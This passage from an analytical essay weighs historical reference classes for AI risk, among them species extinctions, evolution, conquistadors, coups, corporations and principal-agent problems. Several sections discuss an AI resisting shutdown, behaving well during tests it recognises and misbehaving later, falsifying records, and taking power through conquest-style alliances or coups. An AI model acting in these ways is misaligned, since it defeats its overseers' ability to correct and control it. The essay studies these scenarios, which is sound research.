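Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this effect could undermine their bound. They supposed that our species still had to develop something like language or science before anyone could study the record, and they tried four assumptions about how long this took. Under the simplest, where the step has the same chance of happening each year, the bound rises from 1 in 87,000 to at most about 1 in 53,000, however slow the step would normally be. The bound rises no further because a species that typically died out within a thousand years could produce scientists only if they appeared unusually fast, and those scientists would look back on roughly a thousand years of survival rather than 200,000.

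The results were similar when the chance of the step rose over time, or when several steps had to happen in sequence, unless an early arrival was almost impossible. The evidence is weakest if the delay is fixed. If science always took exactly 195,000 years to develop, all scientists would find that their species had survived at least that long, and only the remaining 5,000 years would be evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. With an average of one extinction every 10,000 years, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years would be about 1 in 500 million, and they see no reason to allow for such unlikely survival while ruling out an early start to science. The timing of cultural change also varied widely. Artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but similar behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia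 only about 45,000 years ago.

*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* avoids the problem by using the ages of planets. If cosmic disasters often sterilised planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that such disasters happen less often than about once in a billion years.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no bias to correct. On this view, people should ask what their evidence supports, even though they could not have had different evidence. Thomas agrees that past catastrophes will look rarer to survivors than they really were, but argues that survival is itself evidence that they were rare, and that the two effects cancel out.

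Suppose, for example, that people find two eruptions in the past twenty periods, each of which humanity had a 10% chance of surviving, and want to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is 10% or 50%. If they take their survival for granted, the 50% theory fits the record about fifteen times better, because survivors would expect to find few eruptions even if the danger was high. But surviving all twenty periods was about 24,000 times more likely under the 10% theory. Together, these favour the 10% theory by about 1,600 to 1, the same ratio as if they had counted two heads in twenty tosses of a coin.

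Thomas thinks misleading comparisons have made the bias look real. Someone who fishes with a net with six-inch holes and catches only big fish learns nothing about the number of small ones. Similarly, someone who seeks out ten centenarians and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack learns nothing about the effects of their diet. But if a researcher had picked ten people at random in their youth and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence about the diet. A group's survival is informative only if it was in doubt beforehand, and Thomas argues that humanity's was. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay posted online, also defends the simple historical estimate, though its author claims to be extremely uncertain.

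The remaining disagreement is about whether people may treat their own existence as ordinary evidence. A world that escapes extinction goes on to contain more observers, and philosophers dispute what follows from being one of them. Thomas argues that this makes no difference here, because a hypothetical Martian who is in no danger from eruptions on Earth but has the same records should reach the same estimate as someone on Earth. If so, neither needs to adjust the historical rate to account for humanity's survival.

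For inventions, the dispute over survivorship bias matters less than the choice of what to count. A disaster that killed 10% of humanity would leave the other 90% to record it, so few disasters of that size would be missing from the record. Even for extinction, the fixed-delay model excludes only the years before anyone could study the record. Nuclear weapons and genetic engineering came later, so the decades humanity has survived with them count in full.

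## The arrival of humans among other species

Humanity has survived every natural hazard and every invention so far, but many other species did not survive the arrival of humans. Writers on AI risk often compare humanity to those species and AGI to the arriving humans. In Bostrom's version, as given in the Oxford Martin School's description of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), humans dominate other animals because they have cleverer brains, so the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. If machines surpassed human brains in general intelligence, humanity's fate would depend on the machines in the same way.

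The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this the gorilla problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he notes that about ten million years ago the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and that gorillas now have only the future humans allow them. Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that if intelligence gives people power over other species, then people who build AI more intelligent than themselves will have to find a way to stay in charge of it forever.

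### Power and harm

The argument claims both that greater intelligence brings power over the less intelligent and that the powerful harm the weak. If only the first claim were true, people might depend on AGI as gorillas in a well-run reserve depend on their wardens. Nobody would have to die, but this could still be an existential catastrophe because humanity would have lost control of its future.

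*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes a disaster in which an AI system at least as smart as the smartest human in every domain pursues a goal that almost everyone would reject, and nobody can change that goal or shut the system down. The comparison with gorillas assumes that the AI is more intelligent than humans. It offers some support for the loss of control, because gorillas can't stop humans or change what humans want. It gives no reason to expect that an AI system's goal would be bad.

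In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell argues that a capable machine would avoid being switched off even if nobody built in an instinct for self-preservation. He argues that it would do so whatever its objective was, because it couldn't achieve that objective once it was off, and that it would gather resources for the same reason. He is replying to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks that people who fear a takeover are projecting an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, who says that AI systems will have no such instinct unless somebody builds one in.

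Humans' treatment of other animals fits Russell's reply fairly well. Hunters mostly wanted food and farmers wanted land, and few meant to exterminate a species. Freitas-Groff describes the general pattern as a species moving into an ecosystem and using it without regard for the other species there. This kind of harm requires indifference and competition for the same resources, but not hostility.

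### Large animals after humans arrived

Most of the world's largest land animal species died out within roughly the past 50,000 years. In *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) count 57 species of plant-eating mammals that weighed a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived to AD 1000. The other 46, or 81%, included many relatives of the elephant, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial. Few species of small animals or plants died out in the same period. No other wave of extinctions in the past 66 million years was so concentrated among large animals.

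Losses of large animals were moderate in sub-Saharan Africa and tropical Asia, heavier in northern Eurasia and heavier still in the Americas. Australia lost all its land species of 50 kilograms or more. The dates of the extinctions roughly follow the spread of people. Most of the extinctions in Australia and New Guinea happened between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, while those in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago. Madagascar lost its large animals about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand about 600 years ago.

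The climate was also changing for much of this time, and scholars have argued for more than two centuries about what caused the losses. Svenning and colleagues think climate played little part. Several earlier ice ages were at least as severe and caused no such losses. Elephants and their relatives lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, through many changes of climate, before they vanished from both. Spores in sediment from fungi that grow on dung indicate that large plant-eaters in Australia declined about 41,000 years ago, when the climate there was fairly stable.

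Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing extinctions country by country. The genomes of surviving species provide further evidence because they contain traces of past population sizes. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* reports that the populations of 91% of 139 surviving species declined. The declines became widespread between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, and this timing fits the spread of humans better than it fits changes in climate.

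North America is the most contested case. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, estimated past human and animal populations from the radiocarbon dates of their remains, assuming that larger populations leave more remains. They linked three extinctions to hunting and found five others consistent with climate change. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, objected that this method mixes real changes in population with uncertainty about the dates. They applied different statistics to the same data and found that animal numbers changed with the climate but not with human numbers. Critics then argued that nobody has accurate population estimates for that period, and Stewart and colleagues defended their result in a 2022 reply.

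In *Destructive by nature?*, Cardini (2025) writes that there is large uncertainty about what caused the megafauna extinctions. Archaeologists have found few sites with both human traces and megafauna remains, so it is hard to link particular hunters to particular extinctions. But even if climate change was also necessary, humans could have been decisive if the animals would have survived without humans, as they had in earlier ice ages. The palaeontologists Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky took roughly this view in 2006. They held people almost wholly responsible in Australia and on most islands, mainly responsible in North America, and less responsible than climate in Eurasia.

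Cardini also argues that the extinctions don't prove humans are destructive by nature, because culture changes much faster than genes. Recent recoveries in Europe support this. Svenning and colleagues report that since the early 1960s the number of wolves there has grown more than eighteenfold, and the number of European bison more than 160-fold, as people became more willing to live with large animals. Humans had not become less powerful by 2020, but their aims had changed. This offers some encouragement to people who expect to influence what AGI aims at. It gives less reason to expect that the powerful will become kinder in time to help, since attitudes changed thousands of years after the mammoths died out, and about 47% of the surviving mammal species of ten kilograms or more are threatened today.

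### From extinctions to a probability

Freitas-Groff used this history to estimate a base rate. About half of all megafauna species died out after humans arrived. If AGI affects humanity as humans affected a typical megafauna species, the chance of human extinction is about 50%. But humans are only one of eight living great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Averaged over all eight, the share of megafauna species lost per great ape species is 6.25%. Averaged over about 450 primate species, it is 0.11%.

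The estimate also depends on which species are considered as victims. The top row of the table shows the same division applied to the count by Svenning and colleagues, and the other rows are Freitas-Groff's.

| Animals at risk | Share lost to humans | Average over 8 great apes | Average over 450 primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant-eating mammals of a tonne or more | 81% | 10% | 0.18% |
| All megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
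| Large and medium-sized mammals | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammals, projected over the next century | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

The estimates vary about fivefold from top to bottom and 450-fold from left to right. The dispute over hunting and climate makes less difference than the choice of row or column. If climate alone would have caused half of the losses, the human share in each row would fall by half.

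Dividing by eight gives the expected result for a great ape species chosen at random. In intellectual ability, AGI would be closer to humans, the one species of the eight that caused mass extinctions, than to the other seven. The averages are therefore most useful to someone who doubts that intelligence made humans so destructive.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives reasons for that doubt. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled what happens to mice. Human control over other species also has limits, as people have been trying to get rid of rats for centuries. A single human without help or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so much of human power must come from groups and from inherited culture and technology. Some human societies have conquered others without being any more intelligent.

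This is a good objection to the idea that every increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in power, but it leaves open the possibility of a threshold. Perhaps power grows quickly once a species can pass on and improve what it knows, and among species only humans have reached that point. If so, AI systems would seem to have reached it too, since they already learn from much of what people have written and can copy what they learn from one machine to another. But unlike mammoths, the humans facing AGI would also be past the threshold. We can't tell from the animal cases whether a further gap in intelligence would then matter as much as the gap between humans and mammoths, or as little as the gap between chimpanzees and mice.

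Humans also differ from the animals that died out, which were mostly large, slow to breed and thinly spread, because there are eight billion of us spread across every continent. The 81% figure for the very largest plant-eaters is therefore probably the least suitable one to apply to humans.

The megafauna took thousands of years to disappear, so if AGI acted at the pace of a biological species, the expected loss within fifty years would be close to zero. Freitas-Groff gave some weight to that assumption and some to the assumption that AGI would do as much damage in fifty years as humans had done over their whole history, reasoning that it would carry out at least as much computation. Combining all his species estimates this way gives an average of 6.7% over fifty years, or 0.5% with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few high values. He gave this class more weight than any other,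 although he had no strong view on whether its estimates were too high or too low.

Extinction rates also don't measure loss of control, which is part of the gorilla argument. Gorillas and chimpanzees still exist, so they don't appear in any count of past extinctions, but they can't control how much forest remains. Humans now use about half of the world's habitable land. Someone worried about loss of control could reasonably treat the living apes as examples of the outcome they fear.

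### Invasive predators and other humans

Animals that people have introduced to new places offer a larger sample. An invasive species need not be more intelligent than the native species, but it brings abilities they have never encountered. Using data on island birds, Freitas-Groff estimates that each species of predatory mammal introduced to an island raises a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.58 percentage points. The estimate for introduced plant-eaters is zero, so a newcomer's diet matters as well as its abilities.

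Neanderthals are a closer comparison for people than mammoths or island birds. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) mentions that humans last shared the Earth with other minds that spoke and built technology about 40,000 years ago, in ice-age Europe. Neanderthals hunted much the same animals as the newly arrived humans and lived in the same places. AGI and people might likewise compete for land and energy.

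The evidence on other human species is limited. Researchers recognise about 18 species in the genus *Homo*. Our own may have helped drive one of them, the Neanderthals, to extinction, and there is a weaker case for a second, the small *Homo floresiensis* of Indonesia. Counting only the Neanderthals gives a rate of one in 18, or 5.6%, which is close to the average for the great apes. But most of the 18 died out before modern humans left Africa. Only a handful were still alive then, and none of those survives today, so the rate among them could be anything up to 100%, depending on how far *Homo sapiens* was responsible. Some researchers attribute most of these extinctions to climate. Neanderthals also interbred with modern humans, and many people today carry some of their DNA, so "extinction" may overstate what happened to them.

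### Why most predators leave some prey alive

Very few predators drive their prey extinct. Prey evolve better defences as predators get better at hunting, and when prey become scarce, predators starve and the prey can recover. To eat a species to extinction, a predator usually needs to enter a place where the prey have no suitable defences, and to have other food as the prey run out.

Humans met both conditions on most continents. They could live in almost any climate and eat many kinds of food, so a shortage of mammoths didn't reduce their numbers much. They hunted in coordinated groups with weapons and fire, and their tools improved within a few generations, far faster than slow-breeding animals could evolve. African animals had evolved alongside humans and their ancestors, which probably explains why more of them survived.

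People have no evolved defences against AGI, just as mammoths had none against spears. But unlike mammoths, people can recognise a new danger and respond within months. AI systems also currently depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. An AI system that harmed too many people would damage its own supplies, much as a predator with only one kind of prey would starve if it killed too many. That protection would weaken as machines took over more of this work. The animal cases therefore suggest tracking how much AI depends on people, which would indicate the danger better than a measure of intelligence alone.

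### No gorilla designed a human

Carlsmith thinks a different objection is more important than the one about chimpanzees and mice. Humans arose through an evolutionary process that chimpanzees did nothing to steer, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI and how much power they give it. Bostrom makes the same point when he says that humans have the advantage of moving first.

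How much this difference weakens the gorilla argument depends on how well developers can use the opportunity. Carlsmith adds that their control may be inadequate, and finds comparisons between evolution and present-day machine learning "somewhat sobering". These comparisons draw on the same history as the gorilla argument, but they concern how humans came to have their aims rather than what humans did to other species.

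### Evolution as a training process

Developers train a modern AI system by gradient descent rather than writing its aims line by line. They start with a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and score its output on many examples. They calculate which small change to each parameter would improve the score, make all those changes at once and repeat the process an enormous number of times. Natural selection also improves a design by repeated small changes without anyone specifying what goes on inside. Genes vary at random, and those that help their carriers leave descendants become more common.

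Selection of that kind favoured reproduction for billions of years, yet few people aim to leave as many descendants as possible. They want food, sex, friendship and comfort, and pursuing these tended to lead to descendants in the conditions their ancestors lived in. When conditions changed, people could satisfy the same wants without having as many children. People use contraception, and in more than half of all countries women now have too few children to replace the population.

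Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made this comparison central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In one of their examples, human ancestors who liked sugar got more energy, but their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost none. Nobody who knew only that selection had favoured eating energy-rich food would have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AI systems similarly unpredictable preferences. These might look harmless while a system is weak, because it can then best satisfy them by pleasing people. A much more capable system could find other ways to satisfy them, as humans did with sucralose, and people would then matter little to it.

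Human evolution shows that a process that selects very strongly for reproduction can produce intelligent creatures that pursue other goals. But it is a single case, and it also supports a more hopeful reading. Humans have not abandoned reproduction altogether. Most people still have children and care about them greatly, and more humans are alive than ever. If AI systems cared about people as much as people care about their children, the outcome might be quite good.

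Critics mostly question whether AI training resembles natural selection closely enough. Natural selection acts on genes. The human genome contains instructions for building a brain that learns, along with some built-in rewards such as the taste of sugar, but at less than a gigabyte it is too small to contain an adult's values. People acquire most of those as they grow up. The machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that AI training therefore resembles a childhood more than evolution. People today like ice cream because they have eaten it and enjoyed it. In AI terms, they are new systems trained on new data, so it is unsurprising that they behave differently from their ancestors.

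The philosopher William MacAskill raised other differences between natural selection and AI training in a review of the book. AI developers are trying to produce systems that behave well in new situations, whereas nobody was trying to produce creatures that would keep maximising their descendants in a changed world. Developers can test a system in many environments, including ones they designed to provoke bad behaviour, and can look inside it to some extent. They can adjust one mind in detail during training, while selection could only choose among whole organisms. They can also train against a desire for power, which natural selection often favoured.

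Selective breeding is a useful intermediate case because people did the selecting. They turned wolves into retrievers, which Barnett thought a fairer comparison than chimpanzees. Breeders could see each generation and keep the gentle animals, much as developers can keep the versions of a model that behave well. But a model might understand what its developers are selecting for, which no dog did.

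Those who defend the comparison with evolution can reasonably reply to Pope that, even if AI training resembles a childhood, a child's built-in rewards came from evolution and were only an imperfect proxy for reproduction. Developers face the same difficulty when they choose what to reward. If human raters give higher scores to answers that merely sound right, training will favour those answers. Detailed feedback does not help, because it fits the system more closely to the scores, including the mistaken ones.

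An AI agent can also score well in training while pursuing a different aim from the intended one. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a simple video game in which an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still played skilfully in the new levels, but it had learned to head for the wrong thing. So gradient descent can produce the kind of divergence that the evolutionary story describes, at least in a small system.

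The same experiment also supports the critics. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else in even a small share of the training levels, the agent made the mistake much less often. Natural selection could not prepare people for contraceptives or sucralose, but developers can add training examples of a situation once they have thought of it.

MacAskill's list is therefore a good reason to expect fewer and smaller divergences than evolution produced. It is less reassuring about a situation in which an AI system could really take control and nobody could take it back. Developers can only simulate that situation in training, and a capable system might recognise the simulation and behave well until it ends. Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes success on the first real attempt very unlikely. Their critics expect AI to become more capable gradually, so that developers can find and correct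 milder versions of the problem first. We can't settle this disagreement by looking at human evolution, because nobody was inspecting or correcting its results.

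## Conquerors, companies and governments as more capable rivals

Humans have also taken power from other humans who were just as intelligent by nature. Kokotajlo thinks three such cases show that an AI system might take over without being vastly superior to the people it faced. In the early sixteenth century, Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca empire in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Each usually had about a thousand European soldiers or fewer.

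An AI system would start out in a laboratory with little money and no army. Kokotajlo was arguing against a simple model in which it could take over only with some godlike technology that made it stronger than the rest of the world combined.

### Three conquests

Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, to conquer an empire of several million people. He took the emperor Moctezuma hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan, and ruled through him. The expedition was illegal, and the Spanish authorities in Cuba sent a force twice as large to arrest him. Cortés defeated it in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors. An uprising then drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses. They came back in 1521 with about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, and took the city.

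Pizarro arrived in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised the Inca emperor Atahualpa that he came in peace, then ambushed him at their meeting. He gave orders through Atahualpa for months before killing him. The Spaniards then ruled through puppets. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake the capital. Spain did not fully control the region until 1572.

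Afonso's opponents had more cannons than he did in several battles, though Portuguese ships, armour and guns were somewhat better in quality. He wanted Portugal to control the region's trade by holding strategic ports rather than whole empires. He failed to capture Aden in 1513 and never closed the Red Sea to rival merchants, so Kokotajlo is too generous in crediting him with completing this plan by that year.

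Kokotajlo thinks technology alone doesn't explain these victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have taken over Mexico. He guesses that the Europeans also had more experience with such ventures. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent about a century seizing ports along the African coast. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described conquest as a largely diplomatic process. People tend to back whichever claimant they expect others to back, so each victory brings allies who help win the next.

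An AI takeover might work the same way. Kokotajlo imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, then discovering that the advisers are in charge. The AI systems would need no new weapons, only better software for tasks like piloting drones, breaking into computers and persuading people.

### Disease, allies and division

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall attributes the Spanish conquest of the Americas mainly to epidemic disease, divisions among native peoples and steel weapons, rather than to the conquerors' own abilities. He thinks the expeditions would very probably have failed if any one of the three had been missing.

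At the outset, disease mattered more in Peru than in Mexico. An epidemic had probably killed the previous Inca emperor, and his sons had just fought a civil war over the succession when Pizarro arrived. In Mexico, smallpox seems to have come with the force sent to arrest Cortés, after he had captured Moctezuma. It killed Moctezuma's successor and many of Tenochtitlan's defenders before the final siege. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, and that disease played no part in Afonso's success. Both points are fair, but the stronger one concerns Afonso, who took ports without overthrowing the empires behind them.

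The role of the Spaniards' native allies is harder to discount. About 99% of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan was native. Many of them came from Tlaxcala, a city-state that had long resisted the Aztecs, and they could reasonably have seen the war as their own, with useful foreign help. The Spaniards later broke treaties with their allies and came to dominate the whole region, though for a long time they governed through local elites and existing systems of tribute. So a small group did take control, but it did so by leading one large group against another.

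How modest the Europeans' advantages were is also debatable. Neither American empire had iron, steel or horses. But Spanish guns took about two minutes to reload, and many of Cortés's men gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good.

Even with these corrections, the cases refute the simple model. Cortés conquered Mexico without ever being stronger than everyone else there combined, because his opponents never united. People facing AGI are divided too, and some would gain in the short run by siding with it. But they have more warning than the Aztecs, who first heard of Spanish ships off their coast only a year or two before Cortés landed. People can also study AI before they give it any power.

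### Why three successes give no rate

Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his cases. Three conquerors from the same part of Europe succeeded within a few decades, and he found Afonso by predicting that a third case would exist and then looking for one. This is decent evidence that the Europeans had some real advantage, but it is weak evidence about how often such ventures succeed, because he was looking for a success.

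When someone asked about failed conquistadors after his talk, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. Counting these as failures alongside the three successes would give a success rate of 20% to 33%. But some of them found no empire to attack, so they may not belong in the count.

Several Spanish expeditions to the Americas failed or only partly succeeded. Maya warriors killed or wounded most of Francisco Hernández de Córdoba's men in 1517. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four are known to have survived. Hernando de Soto landed in Florida in 1539 and died three years later, and his expedition lost about half its men without conquering any territory. Francisco de Montejo needed three attempts over two decades to establish Spanish rule over part of the Yucatán peninsula.

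To estimate a success rate, historians would need a list of every expedition of conquest, including the failures. For each one they would need to record its size, weapons, aim and number of local allies, and whether its opponents were already at war or ill. The licences that the Spanish crown issued to would-be conquerors would be a good starting point, although they would not cover unauthorised ventures like that of Cortés. Even a complete list would give only the success rate of attempts, and the chance of an AI takeover also depends on how likely an AI system is to try.

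### Coups, where researchers have counted the failures

A coup is another way for a small group to take power, and political scientists have recorded the failures along with the successes. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define an attempt as an illegal and overt effort by the military or other members of the state elite to unseat the chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed by this definition.

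Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier coup datasets and removed about 800 entries that they couldn't verify or that were other events, such as riots or rebel offensives. This left 457 coup attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. Success rates varied moderately by region, from 33% of 12 attempts in Europe to 56% of 59 in Asia, and varied more by country. According to *coups and regimes*, which uses a later version of the data, plotters succeeded in 9 of 13 attempts in Haiti and in none of 13 in Venezuela.

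The success rate near 50% is for coups attempted at moments the plotters chose. Because failure can mean prison, exile or death, nobody stages a coup without some assurance of success, as *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* points out. Powell and Thyne also exclude plots that never became open attempts, partly because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a register covering 1945 to early 2026, includes conspiracies, and counting them as failures lowers the rate.

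| What the successes are divided by | Successes | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open attempts (Powell and Thyne) | 227 | 457 | 49.7% |
| Open attempts (Cline Center) | 472 | 880 | 53.6% |
| Open attempts and conspiracies (Cline Center) | 472 | 1,161 | 40.7% |
| Years in which a country could have had a coup (*coups and regimes*) | 245 | over 12,000 | about 2% |

The figure in the last row is the most relevant to someone worried about a takeover, and it is about 25 times lower than the figure in the first. The same selection would affect AI. A system that judged its chances accurately would seldom try to seize power and would usually succeed when it did, so a long period without attempts would be only mildly reassuring.

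In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar use this history to explain how people seize power rather than to estimate how often they do. People who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, above all soldiers and officials, and coups often fail because too few of them do. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a handful of people might be able to seize power without that support. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, about secret loyalties that inspections fail to detect, and about a small group having sole access to the most capable systems. They think such a coup could happen even in an established democracy, where past coups have been rare.

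If they are right, the historical frequency is a poor guide, because it comes from a world in which plotters had to recruit. It also leaves out 52 events in which a sitting leader seized extra powers, which Powell and Thyne excluded. A head of government with obedient AI systems would be well placed to do the same. But a government's defenders could use AI too, for example to detect a plot.

### Companies and states

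Companies and governments can do things that no individual can, such as designing an airliner or running a national health service. Freitas-Groff treats them as a further reference class for AGI, on the grounds that an organised group is in some sense superintelligent compared with one person. His measures include government spending as a share of the economy, the share of workers whom governments employ, and the share of the world's assets that companies or governments hold. He reports results from 4.7% to 50%, with a weighted average of 20% and a weighted geometric mean of 29.4%. A geometric mean can't exceed the ordinary average of the same numbers with the same weights, so both figures are best treated as rough.

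A bigger difficulty is that organisations consist of people. A state pension counts as government spending, but the pensioner decides what to buy with it. Shareholders own a company's assets, and many of them are pension funds investing on behalf of individuals. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that it is unclear what belongs to the collective and what belongs to individuals. If AGI controlled 20% of the world's resources, there would be no guarantee that people benefited at all. The figure therefore suggests how much a more capable agent might come to manage, but not whether that would be harmful.

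Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, used companies to object to the standard argument for catastrophe. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) summarises that argument in three steps. First, superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals. Second, the outcomes they aim for will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe, because human values are hard to specify and almost any goal gives a reason to gain power. Third, such systems could take control of the future, either quickly or by gradually accumulating resources.

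Grace then replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Companies pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give a company exactly the goals humanity would want. Maximising revenue can serve people for a while and then harm them. Companies also seek power and are far more capable than any one person. The argument would therefore imply that companies will destroy humanity's future. Few people expect this, so Grace concludes that the argument proves too much. She anticipates the replies that companies are made of humans who can restrain them, and that companies are not smart or coherent enough. She answers that anyone making the original argument must then state these conditions and show that AI differs.

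AI plausibly differs from companies in several ways. A company needs months to hire and train staff, while a developer can copy a trained AI system onto more computers in much less time. AI systems can also work faster than people. Adding people to an organisation helps more with some tasks than others. Thousands of engineers can design an aircraft that none of them could design alone, but in 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who discussed their moves online and voted on them. An AI system might be better than any person at following a single line of thought, an ability a company can't gain by hiring more people.

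The most important difference is that companies depend on their staff. Employees can refuse orders, resign or go to the police, and they have to live in the society that their employer affects. An AI system that ran on other AI systems would lack this check, and so would a company that had replaced its staff with them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the point to governments, which serve people partly because they need people's work and taxes. States that live on oil revenue offer some evidence for this, as the political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy.

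Staff haven't always stopped companies from doing harm. The English East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757 with about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, after secretly winning over one of his commanders. By 1765 it had the right to collect the province's taxes, and it kept collecting them through a famine that killed millions of people from 1769 to 1770. Few of its decision-makers lived among the people it taxed. Parliament later brought the company under control, but Bengal didn't regain its independence. Companies have therefore been more harmful than Grace's objection assumes, at least to people with no say in running them.

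Grace's objection defeats the short version of the argument but not the longer one, which relies on speed, copying and independence from human staff. Those are claims about how people will build and use AI, and they could turn out false. Grace thinks AI systems somewhat more capable than a person would mostly sell their work in the existing economy, with the income going to their owners. She points out that about 100,000 people worked for years on the atomic bomb, and that adding the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann did not make the job quick. This is a good reason to doubt that one slightly superhuman system could outdo a whole society, but a weaker reason to doubt that millions of copies working together could. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would coordinate better than humans.

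### Delegating to a more capable agent

Shareholders hire managers who know more about the business than they do, and patients rely on doctors who know more about medicine. Economists study such relationships as principal-agent problems, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who has different aims and can't be fully observed. If delegation to more capable agents usually went badly, we should see evidence of it in this research.

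In a standard example, an owner can see whether a project succeeded but not how hard the manager worked. Suppose hard work raises the chance of success from 60% to 80% and costs the manager the equivalent of $1,000. A bonus B for success raises the expected reward for working hard by 0.2 × B, so B must be at least $5,000 to make the effort worthwhile. With a $5,000 bonus, a manager who works hard expects to receive $4,000, which is $3,000 more than the cost of the effort. Economists call this surplus a rent. In general, if effort costs c and raises the chance of success from p to q, the rent is pc/(q − p). The rent is larger when the outcome is a weaker sign of the manager's effort, but the owner can still decide whether the project is worth the expense.

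The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2019 that the principal-agent literature gives little support to fears of an AI catastrophe. Agents often know more than their principals and take some advantage of it, but he knew of no general result showing that the principal's losses become disastrous as agents get smarter. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the research in 2020 and found that it offers little evidence either way. Few models include an agent much more capable than the principal. Most also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that somebody will enforce the contract.

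The example depends heavily on both assumptions. The manager in it can only work hard or not, and the owner can lose only the bonus and the project. An AGI might have options the owner has not thought of, such as falsifying the record of success or taking over the owner's accounts. Courts and the threat of dismissal deter most managers from theft, but they would deter an AI system only if it cared about the penalty and expected people to be able to impose it.

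Some results should carry over to AI better because they don't depend on how clever the agent is. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for the measurable part of a job draw effort away from the rest, so an employer may do better with weak rewards or a fixed wage. AI developers face the same problem when they reward what they can score. Unlike employers, though, they can run many copies of an agent through the same test to see how often it cheats.

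## Technology adoption: how fast AI spreads and what that exposes

The harm AI can do depends partly on how many people use it and how much work they give it. There is a long record of how quickly people adopted earlier technologies. Because adoption is a general process, the patterns in that record may also apply to AI, even though a chatbot has little in common with an electric motor.

Discussions of adoption often conflate invention, availability, use and dependence. Invention means a system with some ability exists, perhaps only in a laboratory. Availability means people outside the laboratory can get it, whether or not they use it. Dependence means its users would struggle to do without it, because they have reorganised their work around it or no longer check what it does. Years can pass between one stage and the next, and a survey usually measures only one.

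### The S-shaped curve

Adoption of a successful technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, draws on several generations of sociologists to explain why. A few early adopters show what the tool can do, others then try it for themselves, and most people wait until its usefulness is obvious and the price has come down.

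The usual formula for this is the logistic curve:

F(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here F(t) is the share of people who have adopted by time t, K is the ceiling at which adoption stops, m is the date when adoption reaches half that ceiling, and r sets the speed. The formula follows from assuming that F grows each year by about r × F × (1 − F/K), so growth requires both users to learn from and non-users left to persuade. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/r years.

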